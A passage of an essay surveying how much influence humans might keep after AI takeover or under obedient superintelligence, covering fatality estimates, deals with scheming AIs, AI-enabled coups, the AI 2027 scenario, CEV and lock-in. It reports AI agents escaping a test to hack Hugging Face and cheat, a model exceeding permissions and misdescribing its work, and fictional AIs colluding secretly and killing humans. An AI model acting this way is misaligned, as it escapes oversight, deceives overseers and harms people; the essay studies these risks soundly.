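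Soares and Christiano argued at length about whether AIs would care a little about weaker creatures, under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares paraphrased Christiano as saying roughly that humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has seen, and they ended up caring a little about weaker creatures, so one might start with a 50 per cent chance that AIs will too. On this view, arguments about the quirks of human evolution might lower the chance to 10 per cent, but hardly to 0.1 per cent.

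Soares's best reply is about the form an AI's concern for humans would take. He thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Most of the many ways to care about humans don't leave actual humans alive and well. An AI might prefer improved copies of humans to the humans themselves. One commenter wishes chickens well and would spend a large part of his money to end factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another doubts that a preference for the weak creatures who happen to exist would survive much reflection, in humans or in AIs.

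Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures you are helping, and trying something else or leaving them alone if they hate the help. His argument is stronger here because not wanting to be killed is one of the easiest human preferences to discover. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, accepting that a misaligned AI might keep existing people around and warp them in some direction of its own.

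The most worrying objection to Christiano's argument is that an AI that picks up a trillionth part of human kindness could also pick up a trillionth part of the human taste for cruelty or for dominating others. Christiano agrees that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. His argument gives reason to doubt that everyone would die, but it doesn't show that the survivors would be glad to have lived.

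The discussion of whether AIs might care slightly about humans never really finished. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later request for a proper debate, complained that people were still rehashing the basics. The evidence so far doesn't seem to justify near-certainty that humans would survive or that they would die. Our own species is the only example behind the argument that AIs would care, and the arguments against it rely on guesses about minds that nobody has built.

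### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed numerical estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, though he describes the notes as low-effort and speculative. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts being remade against one's will into a very different person as death, and defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years of the takeover, because of it.

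| Cause of death | Many people die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the human habitat | 25% | 15% |
| AIs actively want people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already killed everyone | About a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for industrial expansion depend on Christiano's argument. Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a slight motive would not be enough because, for instance, an impatient AI might refuse to wait a month or rival AIs might be racing each other. The chance that a slight motive is both present and sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He then adjusts for the possibility that AIs care about humans much more than slightly, or do not want to expand quickly.

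Even an AI that doesn't care about people might spare them if someone else gave it something in return. Greenblatt suggests this could happen through trade with alien civilisations that the AI might meet later, or through "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Soares finds such hopes implausible. It would be unwise to risk eight billion lives on them, and Greenblatt doesn't recommend doing so.

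A reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that the AI would have even slight concern for humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and most of that came from trade with aliens. He makes the good point that if developers had managed to give an AI real concern for humans, there would probably have been no takeover, so a takeover is evidence that they failed. Replacing the 85 per cent with his estimate lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

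Christiano thinks a takeover would have a roughly 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He thinks AI indifference is a less likely cause of these deaths than AIs fighting each other, weak AIs killing people in order to win, or AIs with some particular plan for Earth. In a war, a few days' head start could decide who gets everything, so sparing humans would no longer be a small sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more or less everyone to die.

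These numbers are all conditional on a takeover, so they can't be compared directly with survey estimates of extinction, which include the chance that no takeover happens. They also aren't independent, because they come from a small group of people who have been arguing with one another for years. The estimates change easily. In the comments on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, said "more like 1⁄3 ish" when somebody asked why, and later cut it to 20 per cent.

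### What the survivors would decide

If Christiano is right and the AIs set aside a billionth of what they have for humans, people could be very rich. A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight Earth receives today. People might even govern themselves within whatever territory they were given. Many would probably find such a life almost as good as one in which humans had kept control.

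Even if humans kept a share of resources after an AI takeover, they would not have meaningful influence. The AIs would decide the size of the share and could change their minds. Humans would have no way to pressure them, because the AIs wouldn't need their work, votes or permission. The share would depend on a preference that people hadn't given the AIs on purpose and couldn't correct. Humans could not reverse the arrangement, however long it lasted.

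Ways of keeping humans alive that use less of the AI's resources would leave them worse off. Greenblatt notes that an AI only slightly motivated to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. People in the shelter would survive, perhaps comfortably. Those run as software would depend on the AI for all their computing time, so they could not hide from it.

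### Deals before a takeover

Humans who want a better outcome have to bargain while they still have something to withhold. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. A schemer is an AI that hides its real aims until it has a chance to pursue them. It is "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is about 1 per cent or less.

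A misaligned AI is in a poor position if its developers will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may well want something else. It could try to shape its successor's goals in secret, but this would be difficult, since its developers failed to align it even though they worked openly and had far more resources. It might hope that a victorious successor would reward it for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer now.

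The AI would provide evidence of its misalignment, stop any sabotage of safety research, and disclose what it knows about security holes or signals AIs use to collude. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had done what it promised. After that, the AI could spend it on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or more computing time.

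Trust is the main difficulty. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking everything and values resources in direct proportion to their amount. If it were certain that humans would keep their promise, it should accept any offer above 1 per cent of future resources. If it thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that they would, they would have to offer more than 10 per cent, and an offer that large might look like a trick.

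The AI has good reason to be suspicious. Developers routinely put models into fake situations to see how they behave, and they can implant false beliefs by training a model on invented documents. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. Developers may retrain an AI that confesses instead of paying it.

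An AI may be unable to keep a payment, even a genuine one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a hypothetical company that wires money to a bank account and gives the AI the login details. The AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue if somebody takes the money back, and few people would be eager to defend it. The payer must also be entitled to make the offer. A company can promise its own cash, but no company, and perhaps no government, can promise a share of future resources on behalf of people who aren't born yet.

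Humans have to trust the AI as well. They can quickly check a security hole that it reports, but not its promise never to attempt a takeover. The most practical suggestion in the *Taxonomy* is to stick to small deals that both sides can complete quickly and irreversibly. Lukas Finnveden and two collaborators also suggest that companies attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs that they have deceived in tests.

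Researchers have offered a real model a deal at least once. According to Transformer, Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, to see whether it would stop deceiving the experimenters. Claude took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than offering to put the model's objections to Fish directly. An offer can therefore change what a model does, though it is far from clear that payment was the reason, and Claude 3 Opus was not capable of a takeover.

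Rewarding an AI could also backfire. A standing reward for evidence of past scheming might teach an AI to scheme and save the evidence to claim the reward. If the reward is computing power, the AI may become more dangerous, and a deal that strengthens an AI with repugnant aims could be worse than no deal.

Making a deal with an AI has a great advantage over living on what it leaves after a takeover, because humans set the terms and can refuse. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly AI improves. While a company can fully control its AI, it has little reason to offer it a deal, and once the AI is likely to succeed in a takeover, there may be no credible offer large enough. If capabilities jump from one model to the next, the period between these two stages could be very short or might not exist.

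## Superintelligence that obeys, and the people it obeys

Nobody would have to offer deals to a superintelligence that did whatever people told it to. In the future Tegmark calls the enslaved god, people confine a superintelligence and direct its work, so they also direct the land, energy and capital it uses. A company would probably rather train a system to follow instructions willingly than keep an unwilling one in a box. Either way, human influence over resources depends on four conditions:

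1. The system follows instructions.
2. People can check that it does.
3. They understand enough to instruct it well.
4. Competition does not push them to stop checking.

None of these depends on who the people are, and a dictator could meet all four.

### Following instructions, and checking

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding answers online, according to Small's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked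 Another Company* (2026).

If OpenAI is right, the agents were pursuing their task by means nobody had allowed. Their escape is still a reason to doubt confinement, because they were far weaker than a superintelligence and got out by chaining several security flaws together. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

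In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model was less prone to giving up on hard tasks, which is what customers want, but an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

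It is harder to tell whether newer models are more obedient. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released, stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol.

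Both findings could be true, because a completion rate depends on skill as well as willingness. A model that tried no more often but succeeded more often would still score higher. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model might have behaved differently if it had noticed it was in a simulation. Its most worrying finding is that Astra sometimes recognised in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless.

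OpenAI's record on checking its agents is mixed. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September an agent that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor flagged the problem after 15 minutes, and this time OpenAI stopped the run, about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

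Two and a half hours is quick for a company but might be slow for a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, almost a million superhuman AI researchers work at 40 times human speed. The same delay would give each of them about 100 hours of working time.

Reading a model's reasoning can help catch bad plans early, but this may be getting harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, even though OpenAI calls the model its most aligned to date. Asking the model what it did isn't a reliable substitute, since GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its own work inaccurately.

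The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* describes in some detail how people might check a system much cleverer than they are. Developers go back to a weaker model, Safer-1, which is misaligned but thinks in plain English. By reading its thoughts, they learn which training methods produce bad intentions, and eventually find one that produces an aligned successor, Safer-2. The next model, Safer-3, is too complex for people to follow, so Safer-2 helps to check it, and from then on each model supervises its successor.

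Some chain like this may be unavoidable, but one undetected failure near the start could spoil every later check. In the story, AIs write most of the tests and most of the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) for Safer-4, the first superintelligence, and researchers know they will discover any mistake too late.

The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence about systems like Safer-4. The agents were clumsy enough to get caught, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because of its own test results. Developers may fix these faults long before anyone builds a superintelligence. However, good behaviour in tests would be less reassuring from a superintelligence than from a present model, because a superintelligence would be better at recognising tests. Human failures are the most likely to carry over, because making an AI cleverer does not make its supervisors more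 careful. In June, for example, people received a warning but let the evaluation continue.

### Instructing it well, in a hurry

People who could rely on a superintelligence to follow instructions would still have to work out what to ask for, possibly very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the last hundred years running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a far riskier course.

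Human thinking would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think superintelligent advisers could help significantly, though people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and get it through institutions with fixed schedules.

Relying on advice also moves part of the decision to the adviser. In *AI 2027*, the American president asks Safer-3 how to deal with China. It offers him three strategies: do nothing, race to win, or make a deal. He chooses to race. This is a real choice, but he makes it from a list he could not have written himself, and he can hardly tell what is missing from it.

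An obedient AI can pursue whichever goals it is given, so someone has to choose them. The committee in charge of Safer-3 wonders whether the AI's rules could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. It mostly puts these questions off because it has more urgent things to do.

Competition shortens the time for all of this. In the same story, some researchers beg for more time to test Safer-4, but DeepCent, a Chinese company, is close behind and the project goes ahead. DeepCent also suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it would lose the race if it waited for a slower fix, so it adopts a quick one, which doesn't work. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the scenario, gives the leading American company two strong domestic rivals only a month behind it. That seems closer to the real industry,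 and a company with a month's lead can't spend three months on extra checks without falling behind.

Governments may be under even more pressure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it threatens its rivals' survival, just as one that loses control does. A country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would deter everyone from a reckless bid for dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear war. The threat might have that effect, but it could also lead governments to hide their projects, making them harder for outsiders to check. Partly for this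 reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make data centres more transparent to one another.

AI companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model and paused training of its most capable systems, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace. But giving up a product launch is much easier than pausing for a year when a rival state might gain permanent military superiority.

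### How a few people could take power

If all four conditions hold, resources go where the people giving the instructions want them to go. There may be very few such people.

Even dictators have needed soldiers to fire, officials to pass on orders and workers to turn up, and any of these people could refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader whose AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers no longer needs people who might refuse.

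The replacement could happen openly. A head of state could introduce AI systems into the army and the civil service, one department at a time, and have them all answer to the head of state. Each step might save money and improve the service. It would be obvious only at the end that nobody was left who could refuse an order.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. Someone inside an AI company could train a system to behave normally in every test but serve that person when it mattered. As AIs take over designing and training other AIs, this loyalty could pass to later generations, including those that governments and armies use. The appendices to *AI 2027* describe how a chief executive whose AIs always follow his orders could tell them to make their successors secretly obedient to him, probably without breaking any law.

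A third danger is that a handful of people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Safety measures can contribute to this. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That seems a sensible precaution, but a similar policy for a superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever chose the testers.

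A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. An attempted human takeover could therefore become an AI takeover. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, that would at least suggest that alignment was working.

### A committee in charge

*AI 2027* describes one way this problem could play out. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. An oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down, and the story has one ending for each decision.

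If OpenBrain keeps racing, its AI and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to create a joint successor that serves neither country. The successor waits to act until it is almost certain to succeed, and people meanwhile enjoy luxurious incomes. In 2030 it kills them because they are in the way of its factories.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, shut the model down and then develop the Safer models. Meanwhile the President uses emergency powers to merge the other leading American AI companies into the project, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee has to approve changes to the AI's rules. Every member can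 read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help with a plot.

China's AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and in July 2028 it offers Safer-4 a deal without its government's knowledge. The two AIs quickly agree that Safer-4 will get property rights to most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and would accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few more per cent of those resources. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but Chinese leaders hear only about a decoy peace treaty.

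An obedient AI gives the Americans a great deal of influence over this bargain while it is being made, but much less afterwards. To enforce it, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only an AI that puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. A future American government that regretted giving away part of space probably could not get it back. The public knows only about the decoy, so it cannot object to the real terms.

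Life in this future is good for most people. Poverty disappears, diseases become curable, and people who lose their jobs receive a basic income. But even the richest tycoon ranks below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". The 2028 presidential election is mostly fair because enough committee members vote to give both candidates the same help from the AI. Voters are lucky, since nothing outside the committee could have forced its members to vote that way.

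Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect this arrangement to last. Sooner or later people would realise how much power the committee had, and the committee would have to give up that power or use the AI to subvert democracy. A member who favoured democracy could alert Congress, and if the committee was divided, the AIs would not all work for one side. But some members might want to rule, and others might fear that if they lost power, superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave both outcomes open, but expect the committee members to settle the struggle in 2028, before outsiders know much about it.

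The ending is a forecast based on optimistic technical assumptions, and its creators don't recommend it as a plan. It is useful mainly because it shows that much can go right with the AI while leaving open whether the public will have any control over it.

### Making obedience less dangerous

Making a superintelligence more obedient protects people from the AI but makes them more vulnerable to whoever commands it. A superintelligence that ignores orders might keep resources such as power stations for itself, as the resource-seeking argument predicts, but one that follows every order would help a tyrant keep them. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

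Some research reduces both dangers. In *AI 2027*, a method for reading an AI's thoughts reveals secret loyalties to people as well as misaligned goals, which is one reason nobody on the committee dares to plant such loyalties. More often, though, progress on making AI obey has to come with limits on the people who give the orders.

One approach is to divide authority, as the committee does by sharing logs and approving rules jointly. MacAskill and Moorhouse would divide it more widely, by spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Several independent projects are harder to capture than a single committee, but they are more likely to race each other, and each is another place from which dangerous capabilities could leak.

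A July 2026 essay by the AI Futures Project, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), tries to address the racing problem. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 under a verified agreement between the United States and China, while several companies in several countries advance slowly. More people could then share power, with less pressure to cut corners. But the plan would require a lot of cooperation between governments that trust each other very little, and Kokotajlo concedes that his audience is "probably not going to listen".

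Companies could also publish the rules that their AIs follow. In *AI 2027*, the public receives a version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. A duty to publish would make such instructions harder to hide. It would not be enough to expose a secret loyalty, which by design appears in no document. To find one, outsiders would need to inspect how the company trained the system and confirm that the company was using that same system. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can do at least some of this.

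The most direct response is to build systems that refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection provided by soldiers who refuse to fire. If developers can align an AI with one person, they can very likely align it with the rule of law instead. *AI 2027* suggests testing military systems extensively to ensure they won't help with coups. In a genuine constitutional crisis, an AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out of the dispute and leave it to the human military.

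This reply makes the AI less obedient, but it does not bring back the full danger of an AI out of control, because refusing orders is much safer than acting on one's own judgement. An AI that refuses to take part in a coup still leaves the outcome to people, but it would be starting to govern if it arrested the plotters.

A bigger weakness is that the law doesn't forbid every dangerous act. A government with a compliant legislature can make its orders legal before it gives them, and a chief executive may break no law by planting a secret loyalty in an AI. AIs would therefore also have to refuse some legal orders, especially orders to secretly change the goals of future AIs. Anyone who controlled the training could try to remove these refusals, so this protection works much better if no single person controls the training.

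MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically. Until then, companies and governments don't know which of them will come out ahead, so each has some reason to want limits on the winner. Once only one of them has an obedient superintelligence, it would accept those limits only out of generosity.

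## Superintelligence that governs for humans or replaces them

If it is hard to limit the people who command a superintelligence, one alternative is for nobody to command it. Developers could set its goals at the start and let it run all or part of the world by itself. People would then influence resources only through the goals the developers set, or through whatever the AI kept learning from people.

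Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios have a superintelligence that governs for humans or replaces them: the benevolent dictator, the protector god, the gatekeeper, the zookeeper and the descendants. They differ mostly in the AI's goal. In Tegmark's story, programmers told the dictator to work out what a human utopia looks like by studying people's behaviour, brains and genes, and then to build one. The gatekeeper bans only the creation of another superintelligence, but in Conn's summary this also holds back technology forever. A careless developer who asked only for human survival might get the zookeeper, whose humans "lament their fate".

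A mistake in the AI's goal could be permanent in any of these futures. People who have tried to prevent such a mistake disagree about whether the AI should work out morality for itself.

### Working out what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should predict what humanity would want under better conditions and start from that, instead of from a description of the good life written by its developers.

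In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would begin by modelling people and predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. To see why the third condition matters, suppose Fred wants to kill Steve, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it isn't part of his volition.

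The AI would then judge how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures. "Spread" is how unpredictable the answer is. "Muddle" is how badly a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone will complain tomorrow whether or not he gets a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as he is now.

Next, the AI would look for wishes that agree. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, so this would not be a majority vote. It would also take less agreement to block something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI should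 leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

Finally, the AI would use the same predictions to work out what people would want to put in its place. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or no AI. Yudkowsky therefore calls his proposal an "initial dynamic", a way of starting rather than a final form of government. Within two days of writing the essay, he had demoted his rules about agreement, because a rule requiring compromise would be very hard to remove if removing it also required compromise.

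The scheme is attractive partly because it gives programmers no bigger vote than anyone else and might give rival groups less to fight over. Yudkowsky asks what advice al-Qaeda programmers would give an atheist American who was building a superintelligence. They couldn't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they might tell him to distrust his present opinions and consult a wiser version of everyone, Muslims included. He would want them to do the same if they were building one.

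Whether people would keep any influence is much less clear. Yudkowsky thinks they would, since the AI's choices come from human minds, and he expects direct voting to take over once people's decisions match their volitions. Until then, the AI can overrule Fred based on a prediction about him. Yudkowsky would not let human helpers do this. He thinks they should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans predict badly and enjoy meddling. He exempts the AI because he thinks it would have neither fault, but Fred has no way to check that.

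Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and answer yes or no. He is unsure whether this is wise, because the judge might veto a very good future. He thinks even such a future would contain something that appals us, just as America in 2000 would have appalled many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists.

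He also considers giving each person a separate AI-assisted wish, but rejects this as a starting point because separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the choice could never be undone. A collective process could still decide to split itself into individual ones. This is a good argument for keeping the first step reversible, but it also counts against his own scheme if the first version contains an error that the AI can't detect.

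### A guardian for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought that Yudkowsky's plan would need astounding breakthroughs, and suggested something more modest to buy time. His "AI Nanny" would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, with goals that include:

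- ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basics such as food and housing
- stopping any technology that threatens its other goals
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- listening to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel considers an AI nanny, like government, odious but probably necessary. He argues that nobody can stop technology advancing, and that a permanent halt would be undesirable anyway. He also argues that technology lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, while people are losing the ability to keep watch. A nanny would therefore be worth building if it is much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while redesigning itself.

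That last condition is the weakest part of the argument. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's design avoids one of the hardest of these problems, because the nanny would not rapidly make itself more intelligent. But it would still have to understand what a majority would oppose and recognise good criticism. Because it would control the world's robots, a mistake about either could be disastrous.

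The nanny also gives people less control than its name suggests. Parents can dismiss a human nanny, but this one would be hard to correct because it has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. It would eventually hand over control to another AI, not to people. People would presumably help design the successor, but nothing on the list lets them refuse it. Goertzel considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after launch, but he answers only "Oops" and proposes no remedy.

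The 200-year limit may not be firm either. Goertzel says people could launch the nanny again if they still had no safe plan at the end. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also covers a version designed to hold back further superintelligence forever.

### A moral code from the past

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks it is a mistake to let an AI look for a better morality than ours. His *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) is a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he read as recommending this. He worries that a superintelligence might conclude that humans are vermin and that some worthier species should replace us. Even if this followed from the true theory of morality, he says, we would be entitled to object and try to prevent it. He would feel safer with an AI bound to the morality of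 2014, or even of 1700.

Davis proposes instead that developers choose a group of admirable people who are now dead and tell the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. He offers this only as a minimum standard, good enough to stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a guide to everyday choices.

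MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims, for instance about how easy it would be to build an intelligent machine. But the objection to moral self-improvement doesn't depend on those claims. An AI that revises its morality can remove the part that protects people, and people might be unable to tell this from progress.

An obvious objection to Davis's rule is that admirable people in 1700 included slave owners. The rule only forbids things, so it would not make an AI introduce slavery, but it could stop an AI from helping to end slavery if enough of the chosen dead would have been outraged. Choosing the people well would reduce this problem, though everyone choosing them shares the blind spots of their own time.

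The rule also requires more extrapolation than Davis suggests. Nobody in 1700 had an opinion about who should own the sunlight falling on Mercury, so the AI would have to predict what people of that time would have thought if someone had explained the question to them. This is a limited version of Yudkowsky's method. It is safer than the full version because the AI would use the prediction only as a veto.

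### A valley under three designs

Suppose 3,000 herders graze a valley that a city downstream wants to flood for a reservoir, and a superintelligence allocates all land. How much the herders can influence the outcome depends on which of three designs the AI follows.

In one design, the AI pursues a fixed list of human goods, such as health and comfort, chosen by its developers. If it calculates that a reservoir would help more people, it floods a valley where herders live and gives them excellent houses. It treats any protests as unhappiness to relieve rather than as a claim to answer. If the developers forgot that people become attached to places, nobody can add that to the list later. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about lists of moral rules: if human motivation has 245 parts and the list captures ten, the AI will disregard the other 235.

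In another design, the AI keeps consulting people. It asks the herders and learns that they care most about a burial ground at the upper end, so it builds a lower dam. The herders have changed the outcome, but the AI still decides whom to ask, how to weigh the answers and when it has heard enough. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, it might conclude that the herders would accept the flood if they were better informed, even though they still object.

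An AI that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them overrule it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let *U* be the true benefit to people of flooding the valley. The AI can flood it at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average, or do nothing, which is worth 0. It can also propose the flood and let people block it. If they block it exactly when *U* is negative, this is worth

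E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so asking is never worse. Suppose *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Flooding at once is worth 2 on average, whereas asking is worth 5, because people would prevent the bad case.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the AI learns. Once it is 99 per cent sure that *U* is +10, flooding at once is worth 9.84 and asking is worth 9.90, so a slight loss from delay would make it stop asking. The advantage also depends on people knowing their own interests, and an AI that thought the herders were confused could have good reason to ignore them. An AI that consults people only because it is uncertain may therefore stop consulting them when it is confident and wrong.

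Under the remaining design, people can dismiss the AI. The herders take their case to an elected assembly, which cancels the dam or replaces the AI that ordered it. This gives people meaningful influence in the sense used so far, because they can revise the arrangement without the AI's agreement. It also gives the AI a reason to consult the herders properly.

The power to dismiss an AI needs a good deal of support to work. Davis would give every robot a hidden device that cuts its power when it receives a signal. That might stop one robot, but switching off the system that allocates all land and water could hurt people more than losing a valley. People would need a second system, or trained officials, ready to take over. The assembly would need information that doesn't come from the AI, and it would have to act before the valley was flooded. Whoever holds the switch also has enormous power,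 so this design brings back the danger of rule by a few people.

### Lock-in

All three designs could last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They don't think this would require superintelligence.

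They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if many outcomes were possible before then and far fewer are possible afterwards. Examples include extinction and a world in which every powerful actor permanently shares a narrow set of values.

The argument starts from the fact that written constitutions leave a lot unsaid, which is why lawyers argue about what the founders meant. An institution could instead preserve a whole mind, either an AI or an emulation of a human brain, and ask it about each new case. Ordinary error correction would protect the stored mind. If each of three copies of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world.

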